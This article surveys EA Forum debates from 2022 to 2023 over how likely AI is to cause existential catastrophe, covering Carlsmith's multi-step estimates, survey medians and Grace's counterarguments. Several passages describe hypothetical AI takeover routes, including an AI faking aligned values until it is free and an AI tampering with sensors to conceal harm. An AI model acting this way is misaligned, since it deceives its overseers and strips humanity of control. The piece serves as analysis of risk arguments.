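# Skepticism of high AI doom estimates on the EA Forum, 2022 to 2023

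## The high estimates and the forum that disputed them

The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that studies how to do the most good with money and careers. In 2022 and 2023, several of its members argued that the most alarming estimates of the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) were too high. These estimates gave a 70% or greater chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Few of these writers dismissed the danger, and many put it near 5 or 10%, which is still very high for such an event. The main posts were by the forecaster Eli Lifland (July 2022), Katja Grace, the founder of the research group AI Impacts (October 2022), and the forecaster Nuño Sempere (January 2023).

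### The forum and its neighbors

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, runs the EA Forum. Anyone can register, post and comment, and readers vote contributions up or down. The forum's writers in 2022 included charity and foundation staff, academics, students, forecasters and AI researchers.

Many of them also wrote on LessWrong, an older site about reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Long posts on AI risk often appeared on both sites, so an argument that began among LessWrong's more pessimistic readers could reach the EA Forum the same day. Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that had worked since the 2000s on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI in 2022, had written in December 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI later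 turned to communicating its views. MIRI (2025) dates this change to early 2024 and attributes it to trends in the field that increasingly pointed to disaster.

### What p(doom) measures

In these circles, a person's p(doom) is their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It is a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own figure is 10 to 20%, says that anyone who gives such an estimate is making a wild guess (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Scribner adds that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control.

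In a forecast, the date and any conditions matter as much as the event. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Nick Beckstead led the Future Fund, a philanthropy that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed. He estimated that if someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) by 2070, there is a 15% chance that humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its potential through loss of control of AGI. He put the chance of AGI arriving at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, with about twice as much probability per year at the start of that period as at the end.

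A curve of that shape implies a chance of about 41% that AGI arrives by 2070. Without the condition that AGI arrives by then, Beckstead's 15% becomes 0.15 × 0.41, or about 6%. If the same 15% applies to AGI whenever it comes, a deadline of 2043 gives 3% and a deadline of 2100 gives 9%. Counting only extinction lowers each figure further, by half if half of the catastrophes would leave survivors. Beckstead could therefore truthfully answer anything from under 2% to 15%, depending on the question, without changing his beliefs. None of these figures include the risk of people using AI to seize power, which the Future Fund treated as a separate danger.

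### The pessimists' case

Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong on April 1, 2022. The April Fools' Day date confused readers, but only the title and one of the answers were jokes, and he had said much the same in November 2021. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and he gave the chance of survival as 0%. "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs", a reply by another member, summarizes the post as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible strategy. According to this summary, the right response is to maximize the log odds of survival by adopting the mindset of "dying with dignity". The member took this outlook as given but objected to the mindset as demotivating.

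The log odds of an outcome with probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Every doubling of the odds adds the same amount on this scale, so a project that moves humanity's odds of survival from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 scores the same as one that moves them from 1:1 to 2:1. Measuring progress this way gave people who saw almost no hope of survival a reason to keep working.

In June, Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin* on both forums, introducing it as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". A reader's *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* explains that he counted an AI as aligned if it did not cause an existential catastrophe, and that he thought even that was out of reach.

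Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to do science would not stop at the human level. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter companion list, holds that it would probably outperform human intelligence vastly and almost at once. Developers would therefore get one real attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first failure of a system that can overpower humanity. Yudkowsky also argued that training cannot guarantee the right goal, because it rewards behavior and leaves open what the system ends up pursuing. He compared it with natural selection, which favored only the spread of genes yet produced humans who mostly want other things. Safety methods that work on weak systems may stop working on strong ones, and researchers cannot read a network's goals from its internals. A careful laboratory could not prevent the danger by holding back, because a less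 careful one would build the same thing soon afterwards.

Soares held a similar view. In 2021 he reviewed a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had multiplied the probabilities of six steps to reach about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Soares put the chance at 77% or more. He later objected that doom is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes is enough to bring it about. In June 2022 he described a "sharp left turn", in which he expected an AI's abilities to spread suddenly to many new domains while its good behavior did not. If he is right, years of good behavior by weaker systems are little evidence that an AI will behave well after such a turn.

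### Where the skeptics stood

People usually relied on surveys by AI Impacts to gauge what the wider field believed. In 2022 it surveyed 738 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and in October 2023 it repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reported the 2023 results. Katja Grace, one of the forum's best-known skeptics, led both surveys, which produced the figures that people most often cite as evidence of expert concern.

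| Who | Event | Date or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, April 2022 | AI kills everyone | none | close to 100% |
| Soares, 2021 | existential catastrophe from AI | by 2070 | 77% or more |
| Beckstead, September 2022 | extinction or drastically curtailed potential, through loss of control | if AGI comes by 2070 | 15% |
| Many EA Forum skeptics, 2022–23 | existential catastrophe from AI | varies | about 5 to 10% |
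| Median researcher, 2022 | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none | 5% |
| Median researcher, 2022, other wording | the same, through human inability to control AI | none | 10% |
| Median researcher, 2023 | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none | 5% |

The skeptics held ordinary views compared with the people who build AI. They looked like dissenters because the people around them gave higher estimates. They were still very far from the pessimists. Moving from 5% to 90% means going from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 9 to 1, which requires evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 171.

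The survey medians should be treated with some caution. In 2022 the narrower question, about loss of control, had a higher median answer than the broader one, even though a narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the broader outcome that includes it. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the wording or chance differences between the samples clearly affected the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* goes further and argues that asking about extinction in this way itself promotes the idea.

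The median also doesn't show how widely the answers varied. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023 gave a mean estimate of 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so only about one researcher in twenty was as worried as the people the skeptics were arguing with.

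That is still the newest comparable figure, and Kauk was using it as the human benchmark in November 2026. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* of October 2025 still listed the results as coming soon. A median from 2023 is a poor guide to what researchers think after three more years of rapid progress, and the newer surveys covered other topics. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential risk is not their main concern. This does not contradict the AI Impacts median, because a researcher could believe in a 5% risk of extinction and still worry more about something nearer. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more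 than half of the AI researchers in another survey favor slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Individual estimates still vary widely. Scribner's list for September 2026 includes 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

### Invitations to disagree

Some of the dissent in these months came in response to requests for it. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022), published on July 18, 2022, reports interviews with 22 effective altruists. Trötzmüller recruited them through the movement's Reddit, Slack and Facebook groups, and interviewed only people who doubted that AI could plausibly cause human extinction or who thought the movement overrated AI safety. They were not specialists; half had spent 10 to 50 hours in total on the subject, though a quarter worked with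 AI professionally.

Many of their reasons concerned the technology. Some said that earlier predictions about AI had failed and that current systems lacked an ingredient nobody had yet identified. Others doubted that intelligence alone brings power, because an AI would need money, chips, electricity and human helpers, and somebody would notice and switch it off. Some thought alignment would be easy. One interviewee thought too many things would have to go wrong.

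A second group of reasons concerned the movement itself. Interviewees complained that the case for AI risk originated with a few admired thinkers, chiefly Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and that people outside the movement did not seem to reach the same conclusion on their own. Some suspected that researchers had convinced themselves their own jobs were important. Several wanted evidence instead of analogies and short stories.

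Trötzmüller chose interviewees who were skeptical and did not count how often each reason came up, so the interviews cannot show how common any of these views were. He had studied AI safety for about 150 hours, and after the interviews he still believed the risk was substantial. Some of the technical objections now look weaker. One interviewee said that a computer would never answer a complex question, such as when AGI will arrive, with a reasonable prediction of its own, and that at best it would repeat some expert from the internet. Today's models readily answer such questions. The second part of the remark has held up better, since Kauk asked 241 language models the extinction question, got a median of 10%, and thinks the answers probably echo what humans have published.

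The Future Fund also invited disagreement. On September 23, 2022, it offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its mind about AI. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that "all of this AI stuff" might be "a misguided sideshow", or that they might be worrying too little, and that a better answer could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who moved the 15% figure down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000, and anyone who moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. The fund offered similar prizes for changing its estimate for AGI by 2043. Persuading the fund to adopt Soares's figure would have won three times as much as persuading it to adopt 5%.

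The fund offered smaller prizes for the best reference work or critique, even if it did not change the fund's estimates. Entrants could post on the EA Forum, LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, until December 23. The fund would make the final decision, but it promised to have a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting shorter-term events, check whether it had overlooked a deserving entry.

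The contest ended before its deadline, after FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 amid allegations of fraud and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that payment now seemed very unlikely. FTX had been one of the largest backers of work on humanity's long-term future. Van der Merwe and Stafforini, who wrote a newsletter on the subject, told readers at the new year that they were shocked and appalled.

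Open Philanthropy, a much older funder now called Coefficient Giving, took over the idea with a smaller contest in 2023. The funder invited entries on how likely AGI was by 2043 and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AGI came by 2070. It offered a total of $225,000 for six winning entries, less than half of what the Future Fund had promised for a single entry that greatly changed its views. It accepted anything first posted since the day the Future Fund announced its prize.

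## Eli Lifland's doubts and the estimates made by multiplying steps

In July 2022 Eli Lifland published a list of reasons he had hesitated to believe that powerful AI was both fairly close and very dangerous. He separated the reasons that perhaps should change his estimate from those that should not. He was examining his own reluctance more than attacking the pessimists, and he still concluded that AI was the largest known existential risk by a wide margin.

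### Which doubts should count

Several of Lifland's reasons concerned his own temperament and have no bearing on how dangerous AI is. He enjoyed arguing against the majority and found it boring to agree with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that ranked AI as the most important problem. He wanted children and struggled with the idea that AI would be the most likely cause of their early deaths. He had joined effective altruism to save lives through charity and cared about animals, so he disliked a conclusion that would send most of the movement's talent into one field. He also liked being proved right, which someone who predicts extinction can't enjoy, because they look foolish if the prediction fails and nobody survives if it comes true.

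He dismissed one of his suspicions because it applied to anyone who worried about AI, whether or not they were right. He thought it too convenient that AI experts had found their own subject to be the most important one, and he thought other people who worried knew too little to judge.

Lifland took other doubts more seriously. MIRI's published discussions with other researchers had shown deep disagreement about how AI would develop and which safety work was useful. Many intelligent people rejected the whole concern, and he thought their indifference was some evidence against it even if they had never studied the arguments. The claim that AI would arrive soon and bring either paradise or death, depending on what people do now, also resembled a religious story. He gave this resemblance little weight because successful startups can look like cults too.

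Not all of these doubts support a low estimate. If nobody understands how AI will develop, nobody can rule out that it will arrive early or go badly. Deep uncertainty should move estimates of both 95% and 1% towards the middle. In *Forecasting thread*, Lifland (2022) estimated the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50% that September, which was much closer to Soares's estimate than to that of the forum members who said 5%.

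### Carlsmith's six steps

Lifland attached no numbers to his separate doubts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) had given a probability for each step on a path to catastrophe by 2070, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. These systems appear in the table as "advanced planners".

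| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Product so far | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building advanced planners becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 90% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% |
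| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

Carlsmith gave his lowest figures, 40%, to the third and fifth steps. On the third, he expected that a perfectly aligned system would be very hard to build, but thought a system might only need to behave well in the situations it met. Testing would also expose many faults before release. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of the end of human control, and people would have strong reasons to act after it.

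The first step is about when the technology arrives rather than whether it is dangerous. Leaving that step out and multiplying the rest gives 7.9%, about half of the Future Fund's 15% for a similar question.

Carlsmith treated 5% as a rough estimate. His low and high inputs produced totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also called the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps were false. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He did not publish new figures for the steps, but he had told Soares that he was thinking of raising the fifth, since a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage might be close to losing control completely. Doubling that step alone, from 40% to 80%, would bring the total to 10%.

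### Does multiplying bias the answer?

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argued that the method itself tends to produce low numbers, because people who want to sound reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%. At 50% each, six steps multiply to about 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Yudkowsky had named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and concluded that Trump would probably fail.

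Silver mistakenly treated the stages as nearly independent. A candidate who survives the first few is probably a better campaigner than he assumed, and so more likely to survive the later ones. Similarly, if AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, then probably either alignment is hard or institutions are weak. The probabilities of the later steps should then be much higher than they look today.

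Small changes to the probability of each step change the total a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five steps raises the total from 5% to 12%, and adding twenty raises it to 25%. Subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step's probability is 40% or 50%, yet together such differences move the total across most of the range the forum was arguing about.

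This fragility does not show that the true figure is as high as Soares thought. Carlsmith had also written a three-step version of his argument, with 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. If he had been drifting towards 50% at every step, halving the number of steps should have raised the total. The test is weak because he already had the first answer in mind and tried to keep the two consistent. Soares also tried both versions and got a lower estimate with six steps (69%) than with three (77%).

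Most of the gap between Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates comes from their beliefs about particular steps. Soares's six-step total is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and the third and fifth steps alone account for a factor of more than five. Soares thought developers under competitive pressure would release systems with obvious faults. He also doubted there would be many useful warnings, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone. He thought even a clear warning might change little, since the coronavirus had cost the world trillions and governments had still not banned the riskiest research on viruses. Carlsmith replied that much smaller nuclear accidents had changed policy. He thought an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would lead to research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that kept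 building.

They also disagreed about which outcome needs many things to go right. Soares pointed out that one can also divide survival into steps. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research community. Someone who assigns these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of doom, using probabilities that seem as moderate as Carlsmith's. Survival is then conjunctive, because it requires all three conditions, and doom is disjunctive, because the failure of any one is enough.

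Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. For example, a mediocre research community could solve an easy version of the problem, or people could solve a hard version quickly. He thought an argument has a real structure that its author must try to capture. His example was being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, just after winning the lottery, which really does require several unlikely things. Almost every story of an AI catastrophe includes powerful AI, a failure of alignment and a loss of control, so he doubted that his steps left out most of the danger. This is a good defense of listing the steps, but it gives less support to the middling probabilities he assigned them, since the steps could all be necessary and still tend to happen together.

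### Froolow's calculation

Alex Bates, a health economist who posted on the forum as Froolow, made the most ambitious attempt to use Carlsmith's steps and reached a much lower figure. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's October 2022 entry for the Future Fund's prize, estimated the risk from an out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. Bates argued that people had neglected the effect of uncertainty about each step.

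He surveyed 42 readers of the EA Forum, LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. He adapted the steps to the fund's question by assuming that someone builds AGI, removing the 2070 deadline and separating out disasters that people cause on purpose. Multiplying the group's average answers gave 18.7%, slightly above the fund's own estimate.

Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why humans see no alien civilizations. A computer picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. Low answers have a large effect because no answer at another step can raise the product. For example, four steps at 60%, one at 10% and one at 100%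 multiply to 1.3%.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of these results, which can be far below the ordinary, arithmetic mean. If one forecaster says 20% and another says 0.2%, the arithmetic mean is 10.1%, but the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 2%. Bates took the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities, which gives 2.2% in this example.

Forecasters often pool opinions this way, and there are good arguments for it, but several commenters objected that it is the wrong average for deciding what to do. If the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%, about 101 of 1,000 such worlds end in catastrophe, so a funder should plan for a 10.1% risk. A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation gave a similar example with a bet. You are equally likely to hold a ticket that wins 1% of the time or one that wins 49% of the time, and you gain $80 if you win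 and lose $20 if you don't. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet earns $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a little under 10%, so anyone relying on it would turn the bet down.

The arithmetic mean of Bates's 5,000 results was 9.65%. Another commenter noticed that this figure needed no simulation. When the computer draws each step independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Bates confirmed that multiplying the arithmetic means of the survey answers gave 9.74%. The fall from nearly 10% to 1.6% therefore came from the choice of average, and the spread of opinion had not lowered the expected risk. The fund would have awarded its largest prize for moving its estimate to 1.6%, but nothing for moving it to 9.65%.

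Random mixing causes a separate problem, because people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about the others. One commenter imagined an optimist who gives all six steps 10% and a pessimist who gives them all 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. If a computer instead picks one of their answers at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6%, because it rarely picks the pessimist's answer all six times. Most of the resulting combinations are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, which matches neither person's views.

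Bates argued that the correlations in his survey were modest, but when he kept each person's answers together, the geometric mean rose to 2.3% and the arithmetic mean to 17.3%. The same 42 people's answers can thus produce an estimate of 1.6% or 17%, depending on how someone combines them, and the higher figure is close to the fund's original 15%. The low result also depended on a few very low answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

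These objections weaken his headline figure more than his case for paying attention to the spread. He compared the problem to a house whose yearly fire risk is either 1% or 50%, depending on whether a bad electrician wired it. It makes sense to find out who did the wiring before buying insurance for a risk somewhere in between. He wanted funders to spend more on learning whether the risk from AI was very high or very low, and especially whether people could contain a misaligned AI once it started seeking power.

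### Forecasters with good records

Another way to avoid choosing a list of steps is to ask skilled forecasters for the overall probability. Lifland had founded the forecasting group Samotsvety with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere, and the FTX Foundation asked it for estimates. In September, Samotsvety (2022) published the answers of 11 members, most of whom had at least read Carlsmith's report. Lifland had expected them to be very skeptical when they first discussed it, but nearly all gave at least a 5% chance that AI would take power from humanity by 2070.

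| Question | Combined estimate | Lowest to highest | Members not already closely involved in effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100, if no other catastrophe prevents such AI first | 25% | 3 to 91.5% | 14% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 4 to 98% | 23% |
| AGI arrives within 20 years | 32% | 10 to 70% | 26% |

The combined figures are based on the geometric mean of the odds, the kind of average Bates used, with the highest and lowest answers to each question left out. Even so, the 38% is more than twice the Future Fund's estimate of 15%. The five members in the last column were less worried than the whole group, which suggests that membership of the movement went with higher estimates, but their combined estimate was still above the fund's.

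The range matters more than the combined number. All 11 were experienced forecasters who had read much the same material, yet on the second question the odds implied by the highest answer are more than 1,000 times those implied by the lowest. Evidently, people with good records on questions that resolve within a year or two can still disagree widely on this one. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compared Samotsvety's 25% with a figure of 2.13% from the XPT, a large forecasting tournament. The tournament's question was whether AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. An AI could take over without killing that many people, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other, but the difference in wording seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

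In May 2023, a computational physicist who posts as titotal attacked the assumptions behind such estimates without multiplying probabilities. *The bullseye framework* brings together several of his earlier essays to argue that imminent doom is unlikely. In the usual argument, all possible AGIs form a target with a tiny safe center, and nearly every shot misses and kills everyone. Titotal thought most AGIs would miss the center but be less deadly, because they would make mistakes and humans could beat them. He also rejected the assumption that an AGI would pursue one goal fanatically, so he thought a safe one would be easier to build. His claims imply low probabilities for Carlsmith's third and fifth steps. He also believed AGI was many decades away, which progress since 2023 has made much harder to defend.

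### The dispute after 2023

Lifland moved in the other direction. He joined the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Later that year the group wrote that it expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, ending in systems far more capable than today's. In 2022 Lifland had listed the field's poor understanding of how AI would develop as a reason to hesitate, though he also said this uncertainty could make short timelines harder to rule out.

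The argument about multiplying steps returned to the forum after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control through misaligned AI at 2.6%. He reached this figure with five steps:

- Someone eventually builds superintelligent agents (90%).
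- Ordinary training fails to align them (30%).
- More sophisticated methods fail too (30%).
- Humanity does not shut the project down after a near miss (40%).
- The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that this was the multiple-stage fallacy again. The blogger had anticipated the charge, saying that he had assumed at each step that the earlier safeguards had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. Harms answered that stating this assumption does not guarantee that the probabilities were adjusted enough. For example, if ordinary training fails at the second step, the most likely reason is that alignment is hard, which makes the other methods in the third step more likely to fail too. Raising the third and fourth steps to 60% each triples the total to 7.8%.

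Harms also showed that the method can exaggerate danger. If a forecaster who knows nothing about any particular year gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of a century, the chance of surviving all 100 years is only 37%. A forecaster can get a frightening or a comforting answer from equally casual guesses, depending on which outcome they divide into steps.

Harms also objected to the first step, because the 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence included the possibility of a global ban. MIRI was campaigning for such a ban, and Harms thought it perverse to count the hope that people will heed a warning as evidence that the warning is overstated.

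Bentham's Bulldog still called it insane that the risk was as high as 2.6%, and urged readers to work on alignment if they could. He also gave a separate 8% chance that people would deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, as Harms noted. Together the two come to roughly 10%, most of it from a danger that his five steps leave out.

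## Katja Grace's sixteen gaps in the argument for AI doom

Katja Grace questioned whether the steps of the argument follow from the reasons people give for them, whereas Carlsmith and Bates accepted its outline and put numbers on its steps. In August 2022 she wrote down the case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI as she had heard it in many conversations, and listed the gaps she saw in it. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) appeared on the EA Forum and LessWrong in October. AI Impacts (2022) described it as sixteen weaknesses in the classic argument.

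### The argument and the kind of criticism she offered

The argument has three parts:

- Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they tend to bring about some outcome. Companies will pay for systems that pursue goals, and training may produce them by accident.
- Their goals will probably be about as bad for humanity as an empty universe, because nobody knows how to specify a good goal or how to train a system to have it.
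- They will be able to take control of the future from humans, either quickly, by improving themselves, or gradually, by accumulating money and power.

By "superhuman" Grace meant somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

Grace did not claim to have refuted the argument. She suspected that some gaps had good answers she didn't know, perhaps in writings she had not read. She concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but could not see how anyone came to think it overwhelmingly likely.

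The essay collected 371 points on LessWrong. The person who chose it for the site's featured posts disagreed with most of its arguments but found them very valuable to think through. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein wrote the most detailed response that same month. They thought most of the gaps had been answered elsewhere or disappeared in a slightly different version of the argument. In their version, people keep building more capable systems, and without big advances in alignment this probably ends in catastrophe eventually. Grace had asked about the first systems to pass human level, so some of the disagreement is about timing.

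### Goals without maximizing

Grace's first gap concerns the word "goal-directed". The claim that most goals are deadly holds for a utility maximizer, an agent that always takes the action it expects to score highest on one fixed measure of value. Such an agent can use nearly every resource, so it conflicts with nearly everyone. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube would both be satisfied with red cubes, but they become rivals once there is too little energy for both projects.

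No physical system can maximize perfectly, because the calculation is too large. Grace therefore called real systems "pseudo-agents". They range from a thermostat to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees, with humans in between. Weak pseudo-agents act less like maximizers than people do but still do useful things. She imagined a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without searching for strange new ways to do it.

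She thought buyers might prefer such systems. If a maximizer does terrible damage whenever its goal differs slightly from its owner's, milder versions of the same fault will cost customers money long before anyone dies. Employers also often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Grace expected the market to settle on a moderate level of agency, though probably more than is good for society, because people other than the buyers would bear some of the harm.

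Pessimists also appeal to coherence arguments, which hold that a system with inconsistent preferences works against itself and so has a reason to become consistent. Grace doubted that each repair would help. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it resolves a conflict over oranges and pears by rating them equally, its preferences are still circular.

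Jenner and Treutlein answered that the difficulty of a system's objective matters, not its inner design. They called a system goal-directed if it reliably achieves some objective. A system can drive a car across town by familiar means, but they argued that any system that reliably achieves something all of humanity currently cannot must use new and strange methods. Most such methods include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They expected people to want these hard objectives, such as preventing all disease, and competition to make easy ones harder. Once both parties in an election use AI to place advertisements, for example, each needs a system that can beat the other's.

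This is a good answer to the example of the tidying robot, since nobody would ask that robot to end disease. It gives less reason to think that the new routes are deadly. An unfamiliar drug is a new route to a cure, and finding one doesn't require manipulating anybody. Jenner and Treutlein agreed that safe routes exist, but said nobody knows how to keep a very capable system on them. They also admitted that their sense of how dangerous the decisive objectives would be rested on "fuzzy intuitions".

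### Values and faces

Grace disputed Yudkowsky's 2009 argument that human value is fragile. In his example, if someone wrote down everything people care about but forgot boredom, the best future by that list might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace thought people make such omissions when they write lists, but that modern AI learns from examples instead. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators almost never do. She suggested that if AI learned her values as well as it had learned faces, it might carry them out better than she did.

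She added that human values span a range, since people differ and one person could reach different conclusions after long reflection. An AI whose values fell within that range might be no worse than leaving the future to some other human. She made an exception for a system that understands its situation and fakes the desired values until it is free, since its real goals could be almost anything.

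Jenner and Treutlein granted that a uniformly small error is harmless. Suppose an AI's scores for possible futures never differ from the true human scores by more than ε, and the AI picks the future it scores highest. It may overrate that future by up to ε and underrate the best one by up to ε, so humanity loses at most 2ε. For example, if ε is 5, people might rate two futures at 100 and 93 while the AI rates them at 96 and 97. The AI would pick the second, and humanity would lose 7 points, within the limit of 10.

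They worried about errors that are small in familiar situations and huge in unfamiliar ones. In a third possible future, the AI has tampered with every camera and sensor, so that all seems well while people suffer. The true score of this future might be −1,000, but an AI trained on human approval could rate it at 120, because the human judges would see nothing wrong. The AI would then choose this future, even though its ratings of both ordinary futures are within 4 points of their true scores.

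The argument about faces involved the same disagreement. Soares replied on Twitter that an AI asked for the most face-like image possible does not produce a human face. A LessWrong commenter objected that nobody uses image generators that way, and posted a generator's most typical face, which looked normal. Another answered that a system pursuing a goal looks for the highest-scoring result, so the typical one is irrelevant. Grace's comparison is decent evidence that AI can learn what people value, but little evidence about whether the learned version stays accurate when a powerful system searches for whatever scores best. People are also far better at recognizing a face than a good future, so they would miss more errors in the latter.

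### Power, and what it costs to take it

Grace thought humans were powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries, whereas many introductions to AI risk start from the claim that humans rule other species because they are more intelligent. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace concluded that a machine somewhat smarter than one person should not be able to outdo a whole society. It would probably sell its work, and its human owners would get the money.

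Grace still guessed that AI would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, which limits how much this gap weakens the argument for doom. Jenner and Treutlein replied that humanity will keep building stronger systems until some of them can overpower everyone.

A commenter answered that the ability needed for a takeover keeps rising, because people get better at controlling AI and can use some systems to guard against others. The commenter compared AI with soldiers. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 men, and a far smaller modern force could probably defeat it. But no soldier today could seize even a small city alone, although by Jenner and Treutlein's reasoning weapons should eventually let one soldier take over the world. People who attempt coups also need accomplices they cannot fully trust.

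One of the two authors conceded that their reply had not dealt with this well, but still expected AI to improve faster than people's ability to manage it. The author described a less dramatic failure, in which humans could own the whole economy on paper but find it harder and harder to get what they want from it. The commenter was not sure this would be worse than the present, in which large companies already outwit their customers and most people are still much better off than in the Stone Age.

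Another gap is whether an AI system would have enough reason to seize power. Grace used herself as an example: she wanted a good romance, and controlling the universe would help a little, but the effort required makes the idea absurd. Similarly, a superhuman system with the goal of raising Amazon's market share might never find that its best plan was to murder everyone. Seizing power would be easier for such a system than for her, but nobody had shown that it would be easy enough to be worthwhile. A reply on LessWrong pointed out that even if most systems left the world alone, a single capable one with a long-term ambition could be enough to cause catastrophe, unless the others were willing and able to stop it.

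### Corporations and the remaining gaps

Grace's last objection was that the argument proves too much, because most of it also seems to apply to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do things no individual can, and seek power. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end the world.

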